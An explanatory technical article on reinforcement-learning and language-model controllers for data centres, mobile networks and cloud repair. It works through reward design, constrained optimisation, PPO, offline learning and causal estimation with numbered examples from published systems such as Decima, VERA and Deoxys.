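# Learned Controllers for Networked Infrastructure and the Move from Assisted to Unsupervised Control

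## What is a learned controller, and what does it decide?

A learned controller is software that chooses actions on a running system using a rule fitted to data or experience, rather than one an engineer wrote by hand. The systems consist of many connected units, or nodes, such as the servers of a data centre, the base stations of a mobile network or the substations of a power grid. They need constant adjustment because demand shifts from minute to minute and parts fail. Human operators and fairly simple automatic rules have long made these adjustments. Since about 2016, researchers have trained controllers to make them, mostly by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which software tries actions and uses a numerical score to improve its choices. The baseline controller is the hand-written rule or conventional optimiser that a learned controller would replace or fall back on.

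### The closed loop

Suppose a web service runs as a number of identical copies spread over the servers of a data centre. With too few copies, requests queue. With too many, the operator pays for idle machines. Kubernetes, the most widely deployed software for running such services, includes an autoscaler that settles the number every 15 seconds. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the documentation for this component, gives the rule in full. The autoscaler measures the processor use of each copy, takes the average, divides it by a target that the operator has set, and computes

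desired copies = ⌈current copies × (measured average ÷ target)⌉

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. Ten copies that average 90% against a target of 60% become fifteen. The autoscaler ignores any ratio within 10% of one. Before it removes copies it also looks back over the past five minutes and uses the highest number it computed in that time, so that a short lull does not make it discard copies it will need again moments later.

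In a closed loop like this, the system measures, analyses, decides and acts without a person in between, and the effect of each action shows up in later measurements. Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess's *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003) presents the same cycle as monitor, analyse, plan and execute, around a shared store of knowledge. Belter and Głąbowski's *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes the cycle as still a reference model for automation in telecommunications.

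The autoscaler is a baseline controller, and a line of arithmetic and a few settings determine everything it does. A learned controller can keep the same measurements and actions and replace only the rule that chooses between those actions. *VERA* (2026), a paper on allocating memory to scientific computing jobs, gives the usual reason for doing this: threshold rules react only after use has crossed a limit, and someone has to tune them by hand for each application. For example, if traffic climbs steeply at nine every morning and a new copy takes two minutes to start, a reactive rule will add capacity too late each day.

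### The decision problem in symbols

Reinforcement learning treats the loop as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choices that affect later choices. Its parts are easiest to understand alongside the web service example.

| Symbol | Name | For the web service |
|---|---|---|
| s | state | copies running and starting, load, queue length, time of day |
| a | action | add a copy, remove one, or change nothing |
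| P(s′ ∣ s, a) | transition probabilities | how likely each next state s′ is, given the present state and action |
| r(s, a, s′) | reward | minus the cost of running copies, minus a penalty for late requests |
| γ | discount factor | a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count |
| π(a ∣ s) | policy | the probability of choosing each action in each state |

Training searches for the policy that makes the expected discounted sum of rewards as large as possible:

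E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] = E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ]

E stands for the average over random outcomes, such as how many users turn up. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. With one decision a minute, a penalty an hour away counts for about 55% of an immediate one if γ = 0.99, but only about 0.2% if γ = 0.9. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, so the controller gains nothing by preparing for later ones. With γ near one, a policy can gain by starting copies shortly before nine, because a few minutes of idle machines are penalized less than a queue. Many training methods estimate a value function, which gives the expected discounted sum of rewards from a particular state onwards, or from a particular action in that state onwards.

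The reward carries the whole of what the operator wants. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, warns that a program rewarded for subgoals may achieve those and miss the real goal: a chess program paid for captured pieces might take pieces and lose the game. Real rewards in infrastructure are usually weighted sums. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for the air-cooling units of a server room. Its state held about 80 numbers, mostly temperatures, at intervals of two to five minutes. In a room with eleven units its action consisted of 22 numbers, a fan speed f and a water-valve opening o for each unit. The reward was

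r = r₀ − β₁Σf³ − β₂Σ ln(1 + exp(T − ρ)) − β₃Σo − β₄Σ ln(1 + exp(L − λ))

Here T is the temperature at each cold-aisle sensor, L is the temperature of the air leaving each unit, ρ and λ are their respective thresholds, and the β values are weights. Fan speed is cubed because fan power grows with the cube of speed. The logarithmic terms act as soft barriers. Each is 0.007 at five degrees below its threshold, 0.69 at the threshold, and 5.01 at five degrees above it.

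So in this formula, a large enough saving on fans could in principle outweigh overheating. In *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) object to writing goals this way. They argue that a system must meet its service-level objectives, which are stated targets such as a maximum delay for 99% of requests, and that it is a category error to treat such an objective as one term among others that a policy may trade away. The objection is strong for any hard limit, though a designer can also enforce the limit outside the reward.

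### What the controller cannot see

The model above assumes that the state includes everything about the past that matters for the future. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this assumption, called the Markov property, as a requirement the designer must meet when defining the state. Controllers of real networks seldom have such a state, because they work from telemetry, the measurements that a network reports about itself, which arrive late, averaged or with gaps.

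Even the simple autoscaler has to work with imperfect measurements. It uses an average, so one overloaded copy can go unnoticed among idle ones. A copy that is still starting up may show a burst of processor use unrelated to demand, so the autoscaler sets such readings aside. When a reading is missing, the autoscaler makes a cautious assumption. It counts the copy as idle if the other readings would lead it to add copies, and as exactly on target if they would lead it to remove some. For example, suppose the target is 60%, nine copies are at 90% and a tenth has no reading. Counting the tenth as idle lowers the average from 90% to 81%, and the number of copies required from fifteen to fourteen.

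Theorists call the general situation a partially observable Markov decision process. The controller must choose actions using only observations that depend on the system's state but do not fully reveal it. A designer can supply some of the missing information by giving the policy a series of recent measurements, which show whether load is rising or falling. But past measurements cannot supply information that no sensor recorded, such as what another customer's program on the same machine is about to do.

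### Simulators, logs and live systems

Training needs many examples of actions and their results. Trying actions on a working data centre would provide these directly, but a single miscalculation could lead to a loss of power (Meta, 2022). Meta therefore built a simulator from the physics of its buildings. According to its *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), the simulator starts from a real past observation and predicts the next state and reward for each sampled action. The best pairs of state and action then become training data for the policy. The simulator can also generate weather and loads that the building has never experienced. In a pilot that began in 2021, the policy directly set how much air the fans supplied in one data-centre region. By Meta's own figures, the average savings were 20% of fan energy and 4% of water.

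A simulator is only useful if it resembles the building. Zhan and colleagues consider this so hard to achieve for server rooms that policies from simulators are "hardly deployable". Meta's pilot counts against the strong form of that claim, although it adjusted only one airflow setting, while the server-room controller had to set 22 quantities together. Zhan and colleagues trained theirs on logged data instead, an approach called offline reinforcement learning. Its weakness is that the logs contain only what the old controller did, which was cautious and repetitive, so the value function has to estimate the value of actions that nobody tried. Where the estimate is too high, training steers the policy towards those actions, and the error grows with each update. Most offline methods therefore penalise departures from the logged behaviour, at the risk of learning little beyond it. Zhan and colleagues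 loosened the penalty by building a physical symmetry into their model of the room. They then ran the controller in a production data centre for 2,000 hours in total and measured energy savings of 14–21% in the cooling system, with no breach of the safety limits. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by DeepMind and Google, also lists learning from old data among the difficulties, and reports savings of about 9% and 13% in live trials at two facilities.

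Learning on the live system is rarer, but it has worked. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) had a controller with little prior knowledge regulate the temperature and airflow of a server floor after a few hours of exploration. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), a review, the controller makes random changes within safe bounds, fits a linear model of how the room responds, and then uses that model to plan ahead, updating the plan at every step.

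### Three kinds of decision

A controller's decisions fall into three groups: allocating resources, changing the nodes, and flagging possible problems.

| Decision | Mobile network | Cloud | Power grid | Time scale | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocating resources | Steer traffic from a crowded cell to a quieter one | Add copies of a service | Set the output of generators and batteries | Milliseconds to minutes | Mostly, at the next cycle |
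| Changing nodes | Restart a base station | Reboot a server or move its workload | Open a breaker and take a line out of service | Usually minutes to hours; grid switching acts at once | Often slowly or only in part |
| Flagging anomalies | Trace poor service to a faulty cell | Predict that a server will fail | Spot an overheating transformer | Seconds to days | The flag, yes; what it sets off, perhaps not |

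Time scales differ widely even within one network. *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), from the mobile operators' association NGMN Alliance, puts the faster loops of radio optimisation at 10 milliseconds to one second. Belter and Głąbowski note that optimising the placement of services may take minutes or hours. For cloud services, Khilji and colleagues rate each task by how soon the effect of an action becomes visible and how easily an operator can reverse it. Routing requests shows its effect in seconds and is easy to reverse. Changing the number of copies of a service takes seconds to minutes to show its effect and is partly reversible. Moving a service to another machine takes minutes to hours to show its effect and is hard to reverse. Actions with slower feedback thus tend to be harder to reverse, so a controller has fewer examples to learn from for the decisions where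 mistakes do the most harm.

A single incident can involve all three kinds of decision. Microsoft's Narya system, which runs in its Azure cloud, starts by flagging a server that it predicts is at risk of failing. It can then stop placing new work on that server, which is an allocation decision. Next, it tries a soft reboot that preserves the contents of memory. If the reboot fails, it moves the running virtual machines elsewhere and sends the server for diagnostics and perhaps repair. The flag alone doesn't affect customers' machines, but the responses can interrupt them. Narya chooses among these responses using live experiments and reinforcement learning, aiming to keep interruptions to a minimum.

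### Rules, optimisers and language-model agents

A fixed rule such as the autoscaler's takes little computing and an engineer can read it, but it does only what its author foresaw. A conventional optimiser uses an explicit model of the system and an explicit objective to compute the best plan anew for each decision. Model-predictive control, the planning method that Lazic and colleagues used, is one example. The plan is only as good as the model, and the computation has to finish before the action is due. A reinforcement-learning policy does most of its computing during training. Each decision then takes one fast pass through a neural network, but it depends on thousands or millions of fitted weights that nobody can read as a rule.

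Agents built on language models are the newest kind. They are learned controllers in the broad sense because they too rest on a fitted rule, but that rule was fitted mostly to text, not to the telemetry and rewards of the network they control. Belter and Głąbowski contrast these agents, which interpret context, draw up plans and call other software as tools, with models trained for one specific optimisation task. These abilities make agents more flexible, but also make it harder to guarantee that their decisions stay within set bounds. The time they need for each answer is also an obstacle in fast control loops.

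In practice these approaches overlap. Lazic and colleagues combined a learned model with an optimiser. According to Khilji and colleagues, Google's Autopilot, which sizes jobs in the company's data centres, combines statistics over a moving time window with a trained recommender. *ORACL* (2026), a paper on autoscaling with language models, cites work in which a language model prunes the list of actions before a reinforcement-learning policy chooses among the rest. Under the NGMN Alliance's industry plan for mobile networks, agents would handle slower and more complex questions in the coming years, while existing optimisers, narrow learned applications and deterministic controllers would keep running the fast loops and become tools that the agents can call. In cloud services today, Khilji and colleagues find that production control is mostly reactive and tuned by hand, and that reinforcement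 learning has not reached production at scale.

### From autonomic computing to unsupervised control

The goal of having systems manage themselves is older than the methods now used to pursue it. In October 2001 IBM warned that software was becoming too complex for people to install, tune and maintain. In January 2003 IBM researchers Kephart and Chess described a remedy they called autonomic computing, in which systems manage themselves once administrators have stated the goals. They expected the change to be gradual, with software first collecting information for administrators, then suggesting actions, and then making lower-level decisions itself as trust grew. They also predicted that such systems would greatly reduce human error in daily operation but greatly magnify the consequences of any error in the goals.

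Most later automation still ran on written rules, and machine learning mainly supplied forecasts and recommendations. This began to change in 2016, when Hongzi Mao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to assign computing jobs to machines in a simulated cluster. Work on scheduling, scaling, cooling and radio control followed.

The last step that Kephart and Chess described, in which software acts on its own decisions, does not specify what people do. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the system takes it. With a human on the loop, the controller acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Under unsupervised control, nobody approves the actions or routinely watches. Telecom operators grade the steps in between as levels of autonomy.

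"Unsupervised" has a different meaning in machine learning, where "unsupervised learning" is the search for patterns in data without labelled examples. The NGMN Alliance uses the word in that sense when it imagines future agents that refine their repairs inside digital twins, which are simulations kept in step with a real network. The two meanings are independent. An anomaly detector can be trained by unsupervised learning and still leave every repair to an engineer. The Kubernetes autoscaler does not learn, but in many data centres it adds and removes copies of an application with nobody watching.

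## How does a controller learn to allocate resources?

Suppose the web service runs as ten copies, which Kubernetes calls replicas, and a learned controller now decides how many to run. Once a minute, it reads its measurements and then adds a copy, removes one or keeps the number the same. A minute later, it measures again, computes the reward and stores a record of the observation, the action, the reward and the new observation. Training adjusts the policy using many thousands of these records.

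### The reward in numbers

Suppose the controller's reward is −n − wL, where n is the number of copies of the service, L is the share of requests answered late, and w is a weight chosen by the designer. Suppose also that at the present load, 30% of requests would be late with nine copies, 4% with ten and 1% with eleven.

| Action | Copies | Late requests | Reward if w = 50 | Reward if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
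| Remove one | 9 | 30% | −24 | −9.6 |
| Keep | 10 | 4% | −12 | −10.08 |
| Add one | 11 | 1% | −11.5 | −11.02 |

With w = 50 the best action is to add a copy. With w = 2 it is to remove one, which leaves almost a third of users waiting too long, even though the service, load and machines are the same. The eleventh copy cuts lateness by three percentage points, so it is worth adding only if 0.03w is more than 1, which means a w above about 33. The tenth cuts lateness by 26 points and is worth adding once w exceeds about 3.8. Whoever chooses w therefore also chooses the quality of service, perhaps without noticing. Better training cannot correct a bad choice of w, because it only makes the controller follow the reward more closely, and the mistake may not appear until the controller is in operation.

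### A limit instead of a weight

Most operators would find it easier to name a limit, such as at most 5% of requests late, than a value for w. A constrained Markov decision process lets them do so by keeping the cost of lateness separate from the reward. In the definition that *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) gives, the designer adds one or more cost functions Cᵢ, each with a limit dᵢ, and training looks for the policy that solves

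maximise E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗCᵢ,ₜ] ≤ dᵢ for every i

For the autoscaler, r is now just the negative of the number of copies, and C is the share of late requests. With γ = 0.99, a steady 5% of requests arriving late gives a discounted total of 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 5, so the designer sets the limit d to 5. Meeting that limit takes at least ten copies, however much a machine costs.

The limit applies only to an average. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) also presents the standard problem with a bound on expected cost. A policy could run nine copies in one minute out of every 26 and ten copies in the others. Lateness would average exactly 5% over time and the operator would save a little on machines, but 30% of requests would be late in each nine-copy minute. A limit that must hold every minute needs a different constraint or a separate check.

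Training still uses a weight on cost, and according to *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization* (2023), the most common approach is to learn it along with the policy. The weight rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. In the example, it would settle near 3.85, where nine and ten copies earn the same reward. Training now derives the weight from a limit that the operator can state and check.

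### Q-learning

Q-learning estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. After each record, training changes one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, and η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. For example, suppose w = 50, γ = 0.9, η = 0.1, and the current estimate for adding a copy is −120. The controller adds a copy and receives a reward of −11.5, and the best estimate in the next state is −115. The target is then −11.5 + 0.9 × (−115) = −115, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards it, from −120 to −119.5.

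Repeated updates pass information from later estimates to earlier ones. If a queue forms at nine every morning, the estimates for 8:59 fall first, then those for 8:58, until adding a copy at 8:57 looks better than waiting. But a controller that always takes the action with the best estimate learns nothing about the others, so the controller must sometimes choose an action at random during training.

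A table of estimates soon becomes too large. With 20 possible numbers of copies, 20 load levels, 24 hours and three actions, it has 28,800 entries before counting the queue. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network trained to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the target.

### Policy gradients and PPO

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of the actions directly. Suppose the policy removes a copy with probability 0.2, keeps the number with probability 0.5 and adds one with probability 0.3. Counting only the next reward, with w = 50, the average reward is −14.25. The reward for adding a copy is 2.75 above that average, the reward for keeping the number is 2.25 above it, and the reward for removing one is 9.75 below it. These differences are called advantages. Training raises the probability of actions with positive advantages and lowers the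 probability of the rest. When later rewards count too, a second neural network, the critic, usually estimates the average.

The difficulty is how far to move. The advantages describe the policy that collected the data, and they become misleading once the policy has changed a lot. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that repeated updates on the same data often cause destructively large changes. Their method, PPO, divides the new probability of each sampled action by its old probability to get a ratio u. It then maximises the average of

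min(uA, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where A is the advantage and the clip function holds u between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. A common choice is ε = 0.2. For adding a copy, the objective stops improving once the probability passes 0.36, which is 1.2 times the old 0.3. For removing one, it stops improving once the probability falls below 0.16. The minimum matters when an update goes the wrong way. If the probability of removing a copy rose from 0.2 to 0.3, u would be 1.5. The unclipped term, −14.6, is lower than the clipped one, −11.7, so the full penalty counts and later steps push the probability back down. Clipping does not forbid a large change, but it takes away the gain from making one. The controller then collects new data and u starts again from 1.

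Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or a penalty, it averaged −0.39, because it ended far worse than random on one task. The stability that clipping provides is valuable for infrastructure, where the most damaging events are rare in the training data and one bad update could undo what the policy has learned about them.

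### Scheduling jobs with a graph neural network

The autoscaler chooses among three actions, but the scheduler of a data-processing cluster may have thousands of pieces of work ready to run. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2018) presents Decima, a learned scheduler for Spark, which is software that spreads large computations over many machines. A Spark job is a graph of stages, some of which need the output of others. Decima decides which stage to run next and how many workers each job gets. More workers do not always help. In one test, one database query kept getting faster up to 40 parallel tasks, while another stopped getting faster at 20.

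An ordinary neural network needs an input of fixed length, but the number and shape of the jobs in a cluster keep changing. Decima therefore uses a graph neural network, which works in steps:

1. Each stage starts with a short list of numbers that describe it.
2. A small learned function combines these numbers with the results for the stages that depend on it. Information about a long chain of remaining work can thus reach the stage at its head.
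3. Further functions combine the stages into a summary of each job, and the jobs into a summary of the cluster.
4. A policy network uses the summaries to score every stage that is ready to run and every possible number of workers, and turns the scores into probabilities.

The same few functions serve every stage, so one trained network can handle any number of jobs.

Mao and colleagues trained the scheduler Decima by policy gradient in a simulator. An untrained scheduler soon builds a backlog it can never clear, so they began with short runs and gradually lengthened them. They also accounted for the actual sequence of job arrivals when judging each action, so that the policy was not rewarded just because few jobs had arrived. On a real 25-machine cluster, Decima cut average job completion time by at least 21% compared with hand-tuned rules, and jobs finished up to twice as fast under heavy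 load. These figures are from the original study, and other researchers have since re-evaluated Decima.

### Setting memory limits

*VERA* applies PPO to a smaller decision: how much memory to allow each Kubernetes container, the package in which a program runs. Linux kills a container that exceeds its memory limit. A scientific job can lose hours of computation this way, so operators set generous limits and much of the memory sits idle. At each step, VERA outputs a number between −1 and 1 that raises or lowers the limit by up to 10%, but never below 64 megabytes or above twice the original limit. It observes 14 values. These include processor use and a count of idle steps, because low memory use alone is not enough to tell whether a job has started.

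The reward is highest when a job uses about 87% of its limit. It falls gently below that point and steeply above it, and a limit lower than the job's actual use incurs a penalty of 2 to 4 points. With these rewards alone, the controller could cut the limit drastically, take the penalty once and then collect the efficiency reward for the rest of the job. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100 in total, far more than the penalty. To prevent this, the designers ended the training run whenever an active job exceeded its limit, so that no later reward could make up for the penalty.

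The researchers trained four versions of VERA on 3,353 recorded jobs, then tested each in 100 shadow runs on a live Google cloud cluster. In a shadow run, the controller proposes actions on live data, and the researchers record them without carrying them out. The version that saved the most memory would have reclaimed 31.6% of the gap between the original limits and average use, and would have set the limit too low in one run. Kubernetes' tool for sizing containers would have raised the limits on average, scoring −7.9% on the same measure, and would still have set them too low in 30 runs. A stronger penalty for cutting memory before a job had started removed VERA's one failure, but in the most cautious version it also reduced the memory reclaimed to 9.6%.

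The comparison somewhat favors VERA because Kubernetes' tool relies on a history of past use, which a job running for the first time does not have. *VERA* also mentions ARC-V, a hand-written rule that resizes memory for scientific jobs, but includes no test against it. Every job ran under its original limit, so the trial could not show how programs behave when a tighter limit takes effect, or whether Kubernetes would lower the limit of a running container.

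### Language models as policies

A language model can act as the policy without further training. In *SAIR*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an autoscaler for services that pass each request through several stages, such as preparing an image, classifying it and formatting the answer. The bottleneck moves between stages as the load changes. Every 30 seconds, the system sends a language model the current measurements and past examples of a situation, an action and the reward that followed. The model replies with an action, and a validator replaces any value outside the allowed range with the nearest permitted one. The model's weights never change, so the system improves only by collecting better examples, and it sometimes takes a random action to find them.

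Su and colleagues ran four such services on a machine with two graphics processors, under steady, rising and bursty load. They measured the delay that 99% of requests stay below. SAIR had the lowest or joint lowest delay in all twelve combinations of service and load, up to 50% below the next-best method, though the other methods in this comparison were a fixed allocation, Kubernetes' two autoscalers and a threshold rule. SAIR identified the stage causing the delay in 86% of 200 cases they set up, but in only 70% of those with more than one such stage. Removing the past examples raised the delay by 16.8% on the one service where they tested this.

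It is less clear how much the language model itself contributes. Under steady load, a simple program that repeated the action from the most similar past example did about as well, with a delay of 126 milliseconds against SAIR's 136. When the load rose by 70%, delays were still comparable, but the simple program had four to eight times as many timed-out requests as SAIR in two of three paired runs. Su and colleagues also prove a bound on SAIR's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best available policy would have done under the same conditions. If the model's average error stays constant, the bound grows in proportion to time, so it does not guarantee that SAIR approaches the best policy. SAIR is also limited to slow control loops, because the model takes one to two seconds to produce each answer.

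In *NetRL*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2026) retrained Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. They fed it measurements as numbers rather than text, and replaced its output layer with one that can choose only valid actions. They first trained the model to imitate existing controllers, including Decima, then trained it further with reinforcement learning in a simulator. From each starting state, the training method tried every action, simulated several possible futures and compared their total rewards. It then updated the policy using PPO's clipped objective, plus a penalty for moving too far from the imitated behaviour.

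All the tests took place in simulation. In choosing video bitrates, NetRL scored 23.6% higher on viewing quality than NetLLM, an earlier language-model method with the same underlying model. Compared with the best rival in each task, it cut average job time by 12.2% in load balancing and raised a combined score for throughput and delay by 24.1% in congestion control. However, the hand-written congestion-control rule BBR kept the slowest 1% of round trips shorter, at 2,074 milliseconds against NetRL's 2,462. Knowledge from text seemed to help, since the same network scored only 0.67 on video with random initial weights, compared with 0.89 for NetRL. Peng and colleagues fix the policy before deployment, and each decision takes 15 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor, which is fast enough for many control loops where SAIR would be too slow.

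### Learning from an old controller's logs

Policies trained in a simulator can fail on real machines. Su and colleagues rebuilt two earlier autoscalers, FIRM and AWARE, trained them in a simple queueing simulator, and ran them on a test machine without further training. FIRM never changed its initial allocation. AWARE occasionally changed its allocation, but delay reached 556 milliseconds during bursts, against a target of 200. The test put AWARE at a disadvantage because it was designed to keep adapting to new workloads. Still, the result shows why operators might prefer to train controllers on records from their own network.

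Antenna tilt in mobile networks is a good case because existing rules have already made many decisions that a controller can learn from. Tilting an antenna further down shrinks the area it covers but leaves more capacity for users inside that area. The controller tilts the antenna up, tilts it down or leaves it alone, much as the autoscaler adds a copy, removes one or makes no change. *Off-policy Learning for Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization* (Vannella, Jeong and Proutiere, 2020), from the equipment maker Ericsson and the university KTH, uses 309,435 decisions that a rule made in real 4G networks. The rule mostly left antennas alone, so the logs held few examples of the other actions, and random changes in traffic made the outcomes noisy.

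The researchers compared two ways to correct for the imbalance between common and rare actions in the logs. One gives more weight to rare actions. If the old rule tilted up in 2% of cases like the present one and the new policy always would, each logged up-tilt counts 50 times. The resulting estimates are right on average, but a few noisy records can dominate them. The other method fits a model to predict the outcome of every action. Its estimates are steadier, but they can be wrong where examples are scarce. On held-out logs with the three actions equally represented, the old rule scored −0.079, the weighting method −0.104 and the outcome model −0.138, where lower is better. Both new policies scored better than the rule, but these scores are estimates from logs, and the researchers did not run either policy on a network.

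Safe policy improvement keeps the old policy's choices where the logs contain little data. The method in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) counts how often each action appears in the logs for each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must give that action the same probability as the old policy did. It can redistribute only the remaining probability. Suppose that in some state an old autoscaler removed a copy 10% of the time, kept the number the same 80% of the time and added a copy 10% of the time. The threshold is 20, and the logs contain only three removals but plenty of examples of the other two actions. The new policy must still remove a copy 10% of the time, but it can assign the other 90% to either keeping or adding, depending on which has the higher estimated value.

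In return, the designer gets a guarantee that, with a chosen high probability, the new policy is at most a stated amount worse than the old one. A very high threshold reproduces the old policy, and a threshold of zero removes the protection. The method requires the old policy's probabilities, which operators may not have recorded. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) extends the guarantee to probabilities estimated from the logs, for systems with a finite number of states.

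*Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2020) combined this rule with a deep Q-network for antenna tilt. In a simulated network of 21 cells, the average reward rose from −0.219 under the old rule to −0.151, compared with −0.141 for the best policy the researchers found. The average over the worst 5% of runs also improved. But the results depended heavily on the threshold. The old rule nearly always took the same action in a given state, so small changes in the threshold could greatly alter what the new policy was free to change. The researchers also had to approximate the counts because the antenna measurements are continuous. This protection applies during training. Ericsson has separately tested a shield that blocks unsafe actions while a controller is running.

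### Replacing a controller or tuning it

Decima takes over the scheduler's decisions, but a more conservative design keeps the existing controller and learns only its settings. In *Learning to Score*, Asenov, Deng and colleagues (2026) did this for a scheduler at Huawei. The scheduler first filters out machines that cannot run a job, for example because they lack memory, then ranks the rest by a weighted sum of eight scores, such as how busy a machine is or how long it would take to download the data. The researchers used reinforcement learning to choose the eight weights and did not change the filter. For each workload, the learner tried the default weights and then four more sets, and its reward was the largest percentage improvement among those four.

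In ten simulated experiments on familiar kinds of cluster and workload, the learned weights beat the defaults by 33% and the next-best search method by 20%. In ten experiments on unfamiliar kinds, the margins shrank to 20% and 6%. Tuning made little difference where the network was uniform and the workload simple.

Illian, Khalili and colleagues (2026), in *Cells on Autopilot*, applied the same idea to how idle phones choose a cell. Phones follow standard rules with thresholds that the network broadcasts. The researchers' controller, CellPilot, adjusts six of these settings and starts training from the operator's own values. In a simulator built from the real cell sites of a Brazilian city, the median gain in total throughput was 121% in a small area and 82% in a larger one. Part of this gain may come from a mismatch between the operator's values and the simulator. The operator had tuned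 its settings for the real city, whereas CellPilot trained in a simulator with stationary phones and simplified radio signals. The researchers also had to fill in some of the operator's settings from public sources.

Tuning has practical advantages. Existing hard checks keep working, engineers can read six or eight numbers more easily than a neural network, and they can undo changes by restoring the old values. Tuning still needs its own limits, however. For example, CellPilot can set the minimum signal for a usable cell anywhere from −100 to 0 decibel-milliwatts, and a value near the top of that range would rule out practically every cell for every phone.

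Tuning also limits the controller to behavior the old rules allow. Decima could use the structure of each job, which many schedulers ignore however well their weights are set. CellPilot applies the same six settings to every cell, and in the larger area its median improvement in balancing load was only 3%. Asenov and colleagues accept that replacing a scheduler might bring large gains, but prefer tuning because it is safer and needs few changes to existing software. Neither they nor Illian and colleagues compared a tuned controller with a full replacement on the same system, so it is unclear how much performance tuning gives up.

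## How does a controller decide to restart, remove or reconnect nodes?

Decisions that change nodes are harder to correct than scaling decisions, where an autoscaler that adds one copy too many can remove it a minute later. They are discrete, so a controller cannot test a restart by partly restarting a server. There can also be many options to choose from, and one region of a test power grid offers more than 65,000 switching actions. The effects can take weeks to appear, and a wrong choice can interrupt service for customers who would otherwise have noticed nothing.

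Waiting can also do harm. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) gives the timeline of one failing server in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The server held 16 virtual machines, the software-based computers that cloud customers rent. A model put its probability of failing at 0.7, but the system took no action and placed another virtual machine on it. The server crashed 31 hours later. Azure's control software probed it, tried a restart, waited for a signal of success that never came, and then recreated all 17 virtual machines on another server. They had been offline for 74 minutes. Recreating them elsewhere right after the crash would have saved the time lost on the restart, but there was no way to be sure beforehand that the restart would fail.

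### Restarting a server or moving its customers

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Deoxys*, describe a learned controller that Microsoft built for this choice. It comes in at the end of a fixed sequence:

1. Each server sends a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to a central controller. If the signal stops for a set time, the controller marks the server as unhealthy.
2. If the silence continues, software collects diagnostic signals. These include error codes, the state of the network connection, the number of virtual machines on the server and how often it has recently been unhealthy.
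3. If the signals show a definite fault, such as an uncorrectable error, the system moves the virtual machines to a healthy server immediately.
4. Otherwise the system gives the server time to recover. When that time runs out, Deoxys chooses between a reboot and a move.

The reboot reloads the server's operating system while preserving the state of the virtual machines. False alarms are common, and after one the reboot is faster than moving the virtual machines to another server. But if the hardware has failed, customers wait through a useless reboot and then through the move. Moving the virtual machines immediately avoids the risk of that extra wait but requires spare capacity on another server, which the reboot does not.

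### Why repair records mislead

Deoxys learned from 20,218 past events, all handled by Microsoft's old hand-written rule. Simply comparing the average downtime after reboots with the average after moves doesn't work with such records. For example, suppose the records cover 100 false alarms and 100 failed disks.

| Type of event | Downtime after a reboot | Downtime after a move | Share that the old rule moved |
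|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 10% |
| Failed disk | 60 minutes | 40 minutes | 90% |

Moving all 200 servers would give an average downtime of 27.5 minutes, compared with 32.5 for rebooting them all. Rebooting looks far better in these records, where rebooted servers average 10.5 minutes and moved servers 37.5, because the old rule mostly rebooted the servers with minor problems. The server's condition influenced both the choice of repair and the downtime, which statisticians call confounding.

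Deoxys corrects for this with double machine learning, a method that trains two preliminary models. One predicts the downtime Y from the diagnostic signals x. The other predicts the old rule's action A from the same signals, where A is 1 for a move and 0 for a reboot. A third model then relates the errors of the first two:

Y − Ŷ(x) = θ(x) × (A − Â(x)) + noise

Here Ŷ and Â are the predictions, and θ(x) is the extra downtime a move causes compared with a reboot. For false alarms in the example, the predicted downtime is 6 minutes and the predicted action is 0.1. A false alarm that ended in a move had 9 minutes more downtime than predicted, and its action was 0.9 above the prediction, so θ = 9 ÷ 0.9 = 10 minutes. For failed disks, the predictions are 42 minutes and 0.9. A moved server had 2 minutes less downtime than predicted, and its action was 0.1 above the prediction, so θ = −2 ÷ 0.1 =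 −20 minutes. Deoxys would therefore reboot after a false alarm and move after a disk failure, which lowers the average downtime to 22.5 minutes. The method trains the preliminary models on one part of the data and applies them to another to keep them from memorising the records.

The third model is a causal forest, a large collection of decision trees, because real events do not fall neatly into two types by their signals. Each tree groups the events using signals such as the number of virtual machines, and compares the two actions within each group. The forest combines these comparisons into an estimate for each new event, with a confidence interval.

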